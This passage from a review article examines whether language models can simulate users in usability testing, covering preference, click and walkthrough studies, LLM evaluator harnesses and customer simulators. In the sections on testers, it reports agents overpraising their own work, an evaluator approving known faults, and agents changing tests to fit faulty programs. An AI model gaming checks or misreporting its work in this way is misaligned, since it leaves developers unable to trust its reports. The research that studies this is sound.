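The baseline also made opinion look more evenly divided than it was. Kuric and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and 1 if the votes split equally. It averaged 0.86 for people and 0.93 for the baseline, but only 0.28 when GPT-4.1 simulated one person at a time. With two options, those values correspond to splits of about 72 to 28, 65 to 35 and 95 to 5. Simulated users therefore do vary too little, as critics usually complain, when they answer separately,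 but a model answering for a group can produce too much variety and still get the votes wrong.

None of the five changes improved the match significantly, and simulating people separately made it much worse. Detailed information about the audience made almost no difference. The result for GPT-5.2 is less clear. It picked the people's favourite in 65% of tasks, which was not significantly different from GPT-4.1. Kuric and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the choice of model doesn't matter, but with 78 tasks, they could easily have missed a real improvement of 12 percentage points.

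The models' reasons differed from people's even when their choices agreed. People compared the options and described how a design made them feel. The models praised clarity in general terms, or praised buttons that were the same in every version. They accepted unfamiliar wording that people complained about, and never expressed dislike for all the options. A team could use such a simulation to pick the right design and still learn little about what to keep in the next version.

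This is strong evidence that the models misjudged what people liked. It doesn't establish that the models would miss where people fail, because the participants were choosing between designs, not using them to complete tasks.

### Where other comparisons agree and conflict

Lewis and Sauro reviewed 12 peer-reviewed papers that compared simulated users with people. Five of the papers repeated psychological experiments, three covered surveys, three covered social research, and only one was about UX. Lewis and Sauro counted 9 encouraging findings and 14 discouraging ones.

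The papers agree most about the lack of variety and depth in simulated answers. None of the three that examined variety found as much as expected. In one attempt to repeat 14 classic studies with GPT-3.5, six produced so little variation that the researchers could not analyse them. Three papers also found the simulated responses shallow or unrepresentative of the people they were meant to portray. In one, 19 UX researchers repeated their own interview projects with GPT-4 Turbo. They were at first surprised by how familiar the stories sounded, but over several turns they found that the answers lacked context.

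The papers conflict over which statistics a simulation gets right. In one, GPT-3.5's moral judgments had a 0.95 correlation with people's, although many individual ratings were far off. A personality study with GPT-4 also found high correlations but the wrong averages. In a study of American election surveys, the overall averages roughly matched the real ones, but the averages for subgroups and the relationships between answers did not. A team that checks one of these statistics therefore can't assume the others are right.

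Most of these papers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or models of similar age. Great Question, which sells research software, replies in *What UX researchers get wrong about AI* that critics often judge the tools by how they worked in 2023. Lewis and Sauro accept that findings go out of date quickly, but think it is too early to rely on simulated users for critical decisions. Their review also can't show whether simulated users miss the places where people fail, because none of the 12 papers reported a usability test.

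### Reading a session instead of taking part in it

MeasuringU has tested newer models as observers of a usability session rather than as simulated users. ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking each watched a six-minute video of a real person trying to book a sushi restaurant on OpenTable, and listed the problems she had. Each model did this four times, and four researchers did it once.

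The researchers found nine problems between them. ChatGPT found five of the nine over its four runs, and Gemini found four. MeasuringU also compared pairs of problem lists, measuring agreement as the percentage of all problems on either list that appeared on both. Agreement averaged 66% between researchers, 36% between researchers and Gemini, and 19% between researchers and ChatGPT. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers, because the senior researcher contributed to the list and also decided which problems on it were real.

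The models reported another 11 problems that no researcher had listed. According to Scott, in *AI Found One Real Bug*, MeasuringU judged in a follow-up that one was real, seven were false alarms and three were invented. In the real one, the user searched the page for "sushi" and found nothing, a sign that the filters had failed her. The invented ones included Gemini's claim that she had chosen the most expensive price range, when she had chosen a middle one.

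By these judgments, the two models together reported 17 different problems, seven of them real, for a precision of 41%. They found seven of the ten real problems now known, for a recall of 70%. These figures are rough because they come from only one user and one task. The models also had an easier job than simulating a user, because they saw a real person's mistakes and did not have to predict what she would do.

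## The view that a separate, tuned tester is reliable enough for part of the work

Some developers of coding agents don't trust a model to approve its own work, but they think a second agent can catch much of what the first one missed, provided that it operates the finished product and that someone has tuned its judgments to match a person's. This is easier than simulating a user, because a button that does nothing fails for everyone, and the tester can find it without being as impatient or ignorant as a real person. But these tests cover only part of whether a product is fit for use, since people can still get lost in a product whose buttons all work.

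Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes such a tester. He works at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and was trying to get Claude to build whole applications without human help. When he asked agents to judge their own work, they tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre, a bias that other researchers have measured. A separate evaluator was lenient too, because it was also a language model, but he found it much easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

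### How Anthropic's March 2026 design works

The system has three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator.

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would carry over into everything built later.
2. The generator picks one feature and proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree on what "done" means. Only then does the generator write any code.
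3. The generator builds the feature and checks its own work before handing it over.
4. The evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser, as a user would. It also tests parts that users never see, such as the database.
5. The evaluator grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a minimum score. If any score is too low, the work fails, and the generator gets detailed feedback and tries again.

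Separate minimums prevent an attractive design from making up for a broken feature, as it could if the evaluator averaged the scores. The agreement in step 2 serves as the *test oracle*, the standard for judging whether a tested behaviour is right or wrong. It is also a weak point because the same model plays both parties to the agreement. If both parties omit something users need, the evaluator has little reason to look for it.

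### A game maker that looked finished

Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the result. Claude Opus 4.5 built it twice, once as a single agent and once with the full system. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's program looked about right when he opened it, but when he tried to play a game, the characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to his input. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two of Anthropic's staff, add in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the screen displayed a score and a health level, but the arrow keys did nothing. The connection between the characters and the part of the program that runs the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

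In the full run, the planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features. The agreement for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator found that the rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of a drag, and that the Delete key did not remove a selected item. It also found that users couldn't reorder animation frames, because the server interpreted the word "reorder" as a frame number. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the code with this last fault had passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

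This time Rajasekaran could play the game, but he still found problems. His character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, then got stuck at a wall too high to jump. The program also didn't explain that he had to create characters before he could fill a level with them, and he worked this out by exploring. The single agent's version had the same fault.

Rajasekaran blames the unexplained workflow on the model's weak intuition about products. The curse of knowledge may also have contributed, because an evaluator that has helped to define how the level editor should work can go straight to the right step. The evaluator was good at finding functions that didn't work, but the finished program still had a place where a newcomer wouldn't know what to do next.

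The two runs also can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the full system had a planner too and ran 18 times as long.

### A music program and a better model

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran simplified the system. The generator no longer had to work on one feature at a time, and the evaluator tested the whole application after each long round of building. He asked the system to build a full-featured program for composing, recording and mixing music in a browser. The run took just under four hours and cost about $124.

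In its first report, the evaluator praised the program's appearance but said that several central features were display-only. Users couldn't move clips of music along the timeline, and there were no panels for playing instruments. After another round of building, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording, and that users still couldn't split a clip or drag its edge to resize it. Anyone trying to make a song would soon have encountered these faults. But the evaluator noted that the specification had explicitly asked for the features missing in the first round, so it could find those gaps without predicting what a user would want.

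The three rounds of testing cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. Most of the money went to building and repairing the program, including $42.77 for the two rounds of rebuilding that followed the first two tests.

The evaluator could operate the controls but couldn't hear the music. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

Rajasekaran also found that the evaluator mattered less with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. The tasks were at the limit of what Opus 4.5 could build alone, so the evaluator caught significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks well without help, which made the evaluator an unnecessary expense for those tasks, though it still helped with the hardest parts. He concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is beyond what the current model can do reliably alone.

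This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a team has to test a model's work to learn what the model does reliably. The rule also works better for broken features than for confusing ones. A more capable builder will leave fewer buttons unconnected, but it may still leave out an explanation that users need and it doesn't. Anthropic has released newer models since, so the tasks that need an evaluator have probably changed again.

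### Tuning the tester to one person's judgment

Rajasekaran writes that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent." In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, decided they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs.

To tune the evaluator, he read its logs, looked for where its judgment differed from his, and rewrote its instructions to correct the differences. He found its grading reasonable after several rounds, but the finished applications still had small layout faults, some unintuitive interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator had not tested thoroughly. Prabaker and Wilson say the aim is to correct weaknesses that recur across projects, so that a team doesn't have to start again for each product. Their experiments were mainly on web applications, and they think other kinds of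 product would need their own standards of quality.

An earlier experiment on web page design shows that a tuned evaluator can still disagree with the person who tuned it. Rajasekaran gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores and had it grade pages on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but he regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one.

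Rajasekaran used "functionality" to mean whether users could understand the interface, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing, which is close to the usual meaning of usability. He gave it less weight than design quality and originality because Claude already scored well on it. But a high score from the evaluator is weak evidence that people would manage, and in the game maker he had to guess at the workflow himself. In one run, the generator replaced a conventional museum website with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors navigated through doorways. Rajasekaran admired this as a creative leap, but he doesn't report whether anyone tried to find information in it.

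His account is a developer's report on a few builds. He designed the system, tuned the evaluator, and judged the results knowing which version had produced them. He gives no count of the problems the evaluator missed or the false alarms it raised, so nobody can calculate its precision or recall. His evidence that an untuned evaluator performs badly is more convincing, because he was reporting failures of his own system.

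Even perfect agreement with Rajasekaran would not show that the evaluator can find the failures users run into. Usability professionals often disagree with one another, so an evaluator tuned to one person will probably miss the same problems that person misses. A stronger method would be to tune the evaluator on recordings of users trying some products, then count how many of the users' failures it finds in products it was not tuned on.

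### Checking a tester against existing complaints

A company with an established product could also check an evaluator's findings against what its customers have already said. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (Maiorano, August 2026) proposed a protocol for checking simulated users in this way.

A language model receives a persona, a task and a text description of a screen, and reports one problem in one of ten categories, such as navigation, errors or slowness. Software then sorts real users' complaints into the same categories. The similarity score is the sum of the smaller counts in each category divided by the sum of the larger counts, so identical counts score 1. If simulated users report 90 navigation problems and 10 errors, while real users report 20 and 80, the score is (20 + 10) / (90 + 80), or about 0.18.

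Maiorano tried this with reviews of the dating app Tinder, the Indonesian app Gojek and various Amazon apps, as well as customer support tweets and problem reports from users of software-monitoring tools. The best sorting method, which compared the complaints' meanings instead of matching keywords, gave scores from 0.06 to 0.13 for the reviews and tweets. When Maiorano repeatedly drew new samples from three of the review collections, the scores for those collections fell to zero every time. In a typical run, nearly all the simulated problems were about navigation, while the Amazon reviewers complained mainly about slowness and errors.

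These low scores don't prove that the simulated users were wrong. They were looking at text descriptions of a different product, not using Tinder or Gojek, so they couldn't run into problems such as slow loading. Even a perfect simulation might have scored badly. Maiorano treats the comparison as a way to spot gross mismatches and doesn't claim that it measures whether users would succeed at their tasks.

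The protocol would be more informative if a team compared simulated problems with support requests about the same product. A good score would still be incomplete evidence, because two complaints about navigation can concern different pages, and customers report only the problems they notice.

Maiorano's results also suggest that teams need to repeat their tuning when they change models. The instructions required each problem to begin with the name of its category. GPT-4.1 did this in 23% to 60% of runs, depending on the set-up, while the newer GPT-5.2 never did.

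### Does separating the tester help?

Rajasekaran's comparison changed several things at once, but other researchers have tried to separate the effects. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop of planner, developer and tester, with GPT-5.5 in all three roles. The tester received a copy of the product that it could run but not change, so it could not fix what it was supposed to judge. The system built 45 games, and a benchmark scored them out of 100 for mechanics, content and presentation.

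After three rounds, the three-agent system's games averaged 71.5, compared with 58.2 for a single agent given the same number of rounds to improve its work. The three-agent system used about a third more tokens (the units of text a model processes), but that doesn't explain the gap, because after two rounds it had reached 64.8 with fewer tokens than the single agent used in three.

Yan and colleagues' study supports using a tester, but the tester accounts for only part of the three-agent system's 13-point lead. When they withheld the tester's findings from the planner, the score fell to 65.2, which left about half of the lead. The system was also already 10 points ahead after one round, before the tester's report could have affected the game. Planning and the developer's own instructions must have produced that early lead.

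A longer run by the same researchers shows why repeated testing is useful. Over 70 rounds, their system built a shooting game and recorded 81 problems. Later changes reintroduced 17 of them after the tester had confirmed the fixes.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) compared separate testing with self-testing more directly, and registered their main hypotheses before the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services five times each, along with its own tests. One service stored documents and took payments, one booked rooms and one lent equipment. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first one's conversation, wrote tests from the specification alone and then added more after reading the code. All 15 programs were correct, so Sion and April measured how well each set of tests caught 46 faults planted in working versions of the services.

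| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.1% |
| The same model, starting afresh | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, starting afresh | 85.1% |

The fresh copy did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and tied on the other 34. Some of the difference came from subtle rules that the builder followed correctly but never tested. For example, the builder made sure that a user who repeated a payment request would not pay twice, even after logging in again, but wrote no test that would fail if a later change broke this. The fresh copy's tests sometimes caught such a change.

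Starting afresh may not fully explain why the separate tester did better. It used about 126,000 extra tokens per program and saw altered versions of the program that its first tests had failed to catch. The builder might have improved too, given the same opportunity. GPT-5.5's result doesn't show whether a tester from another company helps, because GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this job than Claude.

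The separate tester also raised false alarms. A team that refused to release any program that failed a test would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. A defect in the researchers' software for running the tests caused most of the false alarms, but 8 correct programs would still have been blocked without it. Fewer than 1% of the fresh copy's tests were wrong, but under this rule a single wrong test can block a release. Rajasekaran's minimum scores could also block good work, and he doesn't report how often that happened.

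The fresh copy was also useful because it identified questions that the specification left open. It often flagged how the document service should handle capital letters in other alphabets, which the builder never did. But it never flagged whether an administrator should be able to read everyone's documents, which the service's users would probably care about.

Scientific software is a harder test of the coding. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, 2026) studied programs that calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. They first examined 249 cases in which an agent checked its program and then submitted it with errors. In 73% of these, the agent's tests covered too few situations, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same mistake as the program. In 12%, the agent explained away a discrepancy or changed the test to fit the program, much as Rajasekaran's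 untuned evaluator excused the faults it found.

Hamdi and colleagues then paired GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. One wrote the program and the other tested it without seeing the source code, and only the tester could approve it. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer, the estimated chance of getting three correct programs in three attempts was 89%. The chance was 69% for GPT-6 Astra alone and 79% for Claude Fable 5.1 alone, but neither could run or revise its code. The study didn't test a single agent with the same tools and budget as the pair, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the separate tester.

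Across both role assignments, testers in this experiment approved all 170 programs, 16 of which were wrong. These tasks had precise specifications and known correct answers, which a tester looking for confusing screens would not have.

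## Do simulated users get stuck where people get stuck?

Researchers can check a simulated user by giving people the same tasks on the same product and comparing where each has trouble. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) did this with two phone apps, looking for *failure points*, the steps in a task where users become confused, take a wrong path or stop.

### Ten people and sixteen runs

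One app taught languages and the other sold trips. The researchers searched both apps for places where users might go wrong, then wrote six tasks for each app around those places. One task was to change the currency from dollars to euros. Another was to find an outdoor day trip in Amsterdam and save it for later.

Five people tried each app. None had used it before, though most regularly used similar ones, and eight of the ten were between 18 and 23. They said aloud what they would press and why, and a researcher sharing the screen pressed it for them. GPT-4 went through each app five times and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times, for 16 runs in total. In each run, one agent played the user and another played the researcher by choosing the next screenshot from a prepared set.

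| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Divergence from the correct paths (0 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Failure points per person or run | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Six of the ten people had some difficulty, while 15 of the 16 model runs completed every task. In total, the people identified 10 failure points and the model runs identified 3, so the models found at most 30% of the failure points that the people found.

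The two human counts are inconsistent. With five people on each app and ten failure points across both, the average person could have found at most five different ones, not 7.5. Perhaps the average includes repeated confusion at the same point, but Zhong and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They also counted any remark that expressed confusion or uncertainty as a failure point, even if the person then pressed the right button. A model that guesses confidently would score low on this measure however hard the screen was. But the completion rates and step counts don't depend on what anyone said, and they also show that the models had less trouble than people.

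### Why people went astray and the models did not

People explored when they were unsure. One participant, looking for a podcast about German, thought "Live", "Explore" and "Review" were all reasonable options. She tried "Live", then "Review", and found the podcasts under "Explore". She explained that as a new user she wanted to see what each option contained. The model also identified "Live" as a possibility, but rated "Explore" more likely and chose it first.

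People also misremembered where they had seen things. Another participant, asked to set a weekly goal, looked in the learning plan because she thought she had seen the setting there during an earlier task. She then tried a special offer and an icon for daily streaks before finding it in her profile. The model made no mistakes of this kind, probably because the researchers gave it a record of every screen it had visited, its choices, and its reasons for them. Real users have no such record, so a designer would want to know about the participant's detour.

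Some of the difference may come from the instructions. With an early, simple prompt, the model acted almost at random. Asked to find a lesson about ordering food, it pressed an advertisement for more German courses. Zhong and colleagues then told it to list every plausible action, rate how likely each was to help, and choose accordingly. They also told it how to recognise when it was going in circles, and had the agent playing the researcher step in if it did. They acknowledge that this tuning may have made the model more rational and less like a person.

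The final prompt also told the model to be exploratory, but the model still picked the most likely option. Going back to the simple prompt would produce more wrong turns, but these would help a designer only if they happened on the screens where people go wrong. The researchers didn't compare the early, aimless runs with people's sessions, so we don't know whether the wrong turns in those runs happened on the same screens.

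Simulated users' tendency to explore less than people may not hold for other tasks either. In the shopping study by Sun and colleagues, the simulated shoppers explored more broadly than the people they imitated, and the two groups' sequences of actions scored only 0.11 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Acting out a failure and predicting one

In the task about ordering food, one participant hesitated between a block of courses and a section called "everyday conversation", and said, "I'm not sure what to do here." The model also identified both as possible places for the lesson, but it ranked them and pressed the more likely one without calling the choice confusing. A designer would need to know about this ambiguity, but a record of the model's clicks would not show it.

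A simulated user can act out a failure, by taking the wrong path or giving up, or predict one, by judging that other people might do so. It can predict failures even if it completes every task. Human experts also predict failures when they answer the four questions of a cognitive walkthrough.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether models could predict where people get stuck in a follow-up with the same apps. As the models went through the tasks, they rated each screen as not at all, slightly or very confusing. They hardly ever chose "very", so the researchers merged it with "slightly". In a simpler version, the models saw one screen at a time from those people had visited, along with the task but no record of earlier steps. Each model did both versions three times.

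In all six runs, the ratings made during a walkthrough predicted where people had been confused, with odds ratios from 2.22 to 7.50. The ratings of isolated screens were much less useful, with odds ratios from 1.30 to 2.19, and only two of the six were statistically significant. Without context, a model rated the list of cities as confusing because the list offered no filter for outdoor trips, although choosing a city was just the next step.

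Context also made the ratings more consistent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 between pairs of runs with context and from −0.09 to 0.62 without it.

The follow-up may have improved on the first study because its answer format included a field for describing anything confusing. The original prompt had already asked the model for this, but the required answer format had no field for it. Before concluding that a model can't detect a problem, a team should check that the answer format gave it a place to report one.

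### What an odds ratio leaves out

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 7.5 means that the odds of a screen confusing a person were 7.5 times as high if the model had flagged it. Zhong and colleagues overstate this by describing confusion as 7.5 times more likely. If an unflagged screen had a 20% chance of confusing a person, the odds would be 0.25. The odds for a flagged screen would then be 1.875, which is a 65% chance, or just over three times as likely.

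More importantly, an odds ratio doesn't reveal how many problems the model missed or how many false alarms it raised. Medical researchers face this difficulty when they evaluate tests for disease. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance of a Diagnostic*, give the equation that connects the three quantities:

odds ratio = [hit rate / (1 − hit rate)] × [(1 − false-alarm rate) / false-alarm rate]

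Here the hit rate is the share of confusing screens that the model flags, which is its recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless screens that it flags. Many pairs of rates give the same odds ratio, as these calculations for the lowest and highest ratios in the follow-up show:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if the odds ratio is 2.22 | Hit rate if the odds ratio is 7.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 28% |
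| 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 30% | 49% | 76% |
| 50% | 69% | 88% |

Suppose an app has 100 screens, of which 20 confuse people, and the odds ratio is 7.5. A cautious model with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 17 screens. Nine of these would be confusing, and the model would miss the other 11. A model with a 50% false-alarm rate would flag 58 screens, 18 of them confusing, and miss only two. The first model's list is short but omits most of the problems, while the second's includes more than half the app. A design team would use these lists very differently, and Zhong and colleagues don't report which kind their models produced. (The equation is only approximate for their results, because they also adjusted for differences between people and tasks.)

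The follow-up has two other weaknesses. It used the same ten people and the same apps, so it doesn't show that the ratings would work on another product. And a model that takes nearly the shortest path visits few of the screens people reach by mistake, so in a walkthrough it has little chance to notice that one is hard to leave.

Even so, asking a model to predict where people will struggle looks more promising than having it act as a user. In the earlier test with the US tax agency's menus, ChatGPT likewise found almost everything when it did the tasks itself, but it estimated fairly well how hard the average person would find each one. A team that uses a model this way is doing an inspection, though, and has to expect the false alarms that inspections produce.

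### Where people click first

*What Would GPT Click* (May 2026), by the three UXtweak researchers who simulated the 29 preference tests, compared models with far more people on a simpler task. In a first-click test, participants see a picture of a page and a task, and click where they would start. The researchers obtained 12 such studies, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks, from organisations that had run them for their own purposes. Most of the tasks were on desktop websites.

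GPT-4.1 couldn't reliably give the coordinates of things on the page, so the researchers supplied a list of clickable elements with the picture. In the main version, GPT-4.1 received a description of all the participants and estimated how many would click each element. In another version, it took on one participant's profile at a time and chose where to click. GPT-4.1 was therefore predicting users' behavior in the main version and acting as a user in the other, though the researchers didn't describe the versions this way.

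| | People | GPT-4.1 predicting a group's clicks | GPT-4.1 acting as one person at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements chosen at least once, per task | 9.0 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Spread of clicks (0 = all on one element, 1 = even) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Tasks with significantly different clicks from people's | – | 53% | 96% |

When GPT-4.1 simulated individual users, nearly all of them clicked the same thing, whatever their age, education or personality. It did better when it predicted for the group, picking the most popular first click in 71% of the 45 tasks. A designer who relied on those predictions would still have been wrong in about 13 tasks.

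The element GPT-4.1 clicked most was always related in meaning to the wording of the task. People made such connections too, and when the task contained the label of the right button, most of them clicked it. But they also clicked labels that looked like the right one but meant something else, banners they expected to be links, and contact pages when nothing else seemed to fit. GPT-4.1 mostly didn't reproduce these clicks. It sometimes clicked people's second or third choice no more often than elements that hardly anyone had chosen.

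These omissions matter more for usability than you might expect from the 71%. Suppose 60% of people click the right menu and 25% click a banner that leads nowhere. A usability test should reveal the problem with the banner. A simulation that sends 95% of its users to the right menu would correctly predict the most common choice but hide that problem. The researchers conclude that if a label closely matches the task, the model will predict the designer's intention better than users' behaviour. Critics of simulated users had suspected this, and here the evidence comes from real pages where people are known to take wrong turns.

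GPT-5.2, the newer model in the study, spread its clicks over 6.5 elements per task but didn't match people significantly better than GPT-4.1 did. In one case it predicted a misunderstanding of labels that GPT-4.1 had missed, but in others it repeated GPT-4.1's errors and made them worse.

The set-up may have contributed to the result, because a written list of labels encourages a model to match words. The studies also had an average of 286 participants, so even modest differences could be statistically significant. The researchers go too far when they conclude that models can't predict behaviour in longer usability tests either. They asked GPT-4.1 where people would click, but not which labels people would misread, and the walkthrough study suggests that asking directly about confusion can change the results.

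### Agents have difficulties of their own

Simulated users sometimes fail, but a failure may not point to a problem with the design. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), an agent using a mouse and keyboard completed 78.3% of 60 everyday computer tasks. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later used 30 of these tasks to compare how agents and people work. It labelled the recorded sessions of eight sighted people, eight blind people and two agents at several levels, from single keypresses up to goals.

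At the level of methods, such as opening or editing a file, the mouse-and-keyboard agent seemed to behave much like sighted people. Its patterns scored 73.5 out of 100 for similarity to theirs, while sighted people scored 76.8 for similarity to one another. But both agents made fewer corrections than people and often left out side goals such as looking for help. Observers in usability tests rely on corrections and side goals to tell when someone is in difficulty. A team that compared only methods and completed tasks could conclude that the agent was a good stand-in without noticing that it showed fewer of these signs.

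Agents often fail for reasons that wouldn't trouble a person. *ComponentBench* (2026) measured how closely agents' failures tracked the kinds of difficulty built into its tasks. The correlation was 0.44 for the need to act precisely, such as hitting a small target, but only 0.09 for the need to tell similar options apart. In the walkthrough study, having to choose between similar options made people hesitate.

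Agents also fail on interfaces that are designed well for people. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested two openly available models, Qwen3-VL and OpenCUA, on interfaces built to follow Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, and the models succeeded in only 13% and 12% of attempts. After the researchers made the visual state of the controls easier for agents to perceive, the rates rose to 31% and 32%. A team that used these agents as simulated users would have spent time on problems that may not have affected any person.

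Agents also get stuck where people don't. According to *OS-Omni* (2026), people cope well with pop-up dialogs and small layout changes that can stop an agent, but may be slower at repetitive data entry. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (Gao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train these agents to complete tasks without explicitly modelling how people behave. As agents improve, they will probably raise fewer of these false alarms. They will also complete more tasks that people find hard, so their failures will reveal even less about where people get stuck.

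### Why a thousand copies can miss the same problem

Running more simulated users is cheap, but it can make up for their weaknesses only if each one has some chance of revealing a given problem. The discovery formula gives the share of problems found by n testers as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one tester reveals a given problem. This share approaches 100% as n grows only if p is above zero.

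If 10% of people misread a label, a test with five independent participants has a 41% chance of including at least one who misreads it. With 20 participants the chance is 88%, and with 50 it is 99.5%. But if a simulated user always knows what the label means, its chance of misreading it is zero, so even a thousand copies are certain to miss the problem.

Most products will have some problems that a simulated user can run into and others that it can't. If f is the share that it can run into, and it has the same chance p of revealing each of those, the formula becomes:

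share found = f × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The share of problems found never exceeds f, however many simulated users the team runs. Suppose an app has ten problems and simulated users can run into three of them, so f is 30%. Those would be the numbers in the walkthrough study if the models' failure points were among the people's ten. If p is 31% for those three problems, five simulated users find 25% of all the problems, and twenty or even a thousand find almost exactly 30%.

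The team wouldn't see this limit in its own data. After 20 sessions, it would have found three problems about six times each, and no new ones for a long while. By the usual reasoning, that pattern means the test has found nearly everything. The team estimates p only from the problems its testers have found, so the seven missing problems don't affect the estimate.

A test in which no simulated user gets stuck is misleading for the same reason. If a thousand independent people all got past a screen without trouble, the team could be 95% confident that the screen troubles fewer than about 0.3% of such people. If a thousand copies of a model got past it, the team would learn a lot about the model but very little about people.

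Adding variety helps only if it changes what the simulated users overlook. In the first-click study, replacing detailed profiles with a generic description made no significant difference to the clicks. Repeating whole simulations also changed so little in early trials that the researchers ran each one only once. Using a second company's model may help more. In the walkthrough follow-up, GPT-4 and Gemini agreed less with each other in their confusion ratings than each did with its own repeated runs, so together they might flag problems that one would miss. But when the two models acted as users, they found only three failure points between them.

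Human testers vary widely, so small tests are unreliable, but larger ones are worth running. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%.

People can share blind spots too. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) warns that the formula holds only for comparable users, and that a site for both children and parents needs testers from each group. Eight of the ten people in the walkthrough study were aged 18 to 23, so they may all have overlooked something that would stop a 70-year-old. A team can see that older people are missing from its sample and recruit some. With a simulated user, the team usually can't tell which problems have a p of zero until it has watched some people.

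## Do simulated customers behave and judge like real ones?

Language models also play customers in conversations with a product that is itself a language model, such as an agent that changes airline bookings. The agent can fail by asking for details the customer doesn't know or by changing the wrong booking. In two studies from 2026, people took the simulated customer's place in the same test, so their results can be compared directly with the simulator's.

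### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A language model with private instructions plays the customer and sees only the agent's messages.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and wants to know both amounts. In the instructions, she is also in debt, sad and very brief. Afterwards, software compares the database with the one correct result. The agent passes if it has returned the bottle, changed nothing else and mentioned the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

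This check is the test oracle, and it does not cover how the conversation went. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass while breaking the policy, for example by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep the agent, the tasks and the automatic check the same. Any difference in the results beyond chance must then come from the customer.

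### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 American adults to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which made 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models played the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, passing up to 77.8% of the time.

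To measure how closely each simulator resembled people, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare habits of conversation, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. The score for each habit is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Of the other two scores, one compares the ratings that models and people gave the agent, and the other compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average.

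| | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people | People compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information they give, and when | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Task outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Average (the index) | 76.0 | 92.7 |

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

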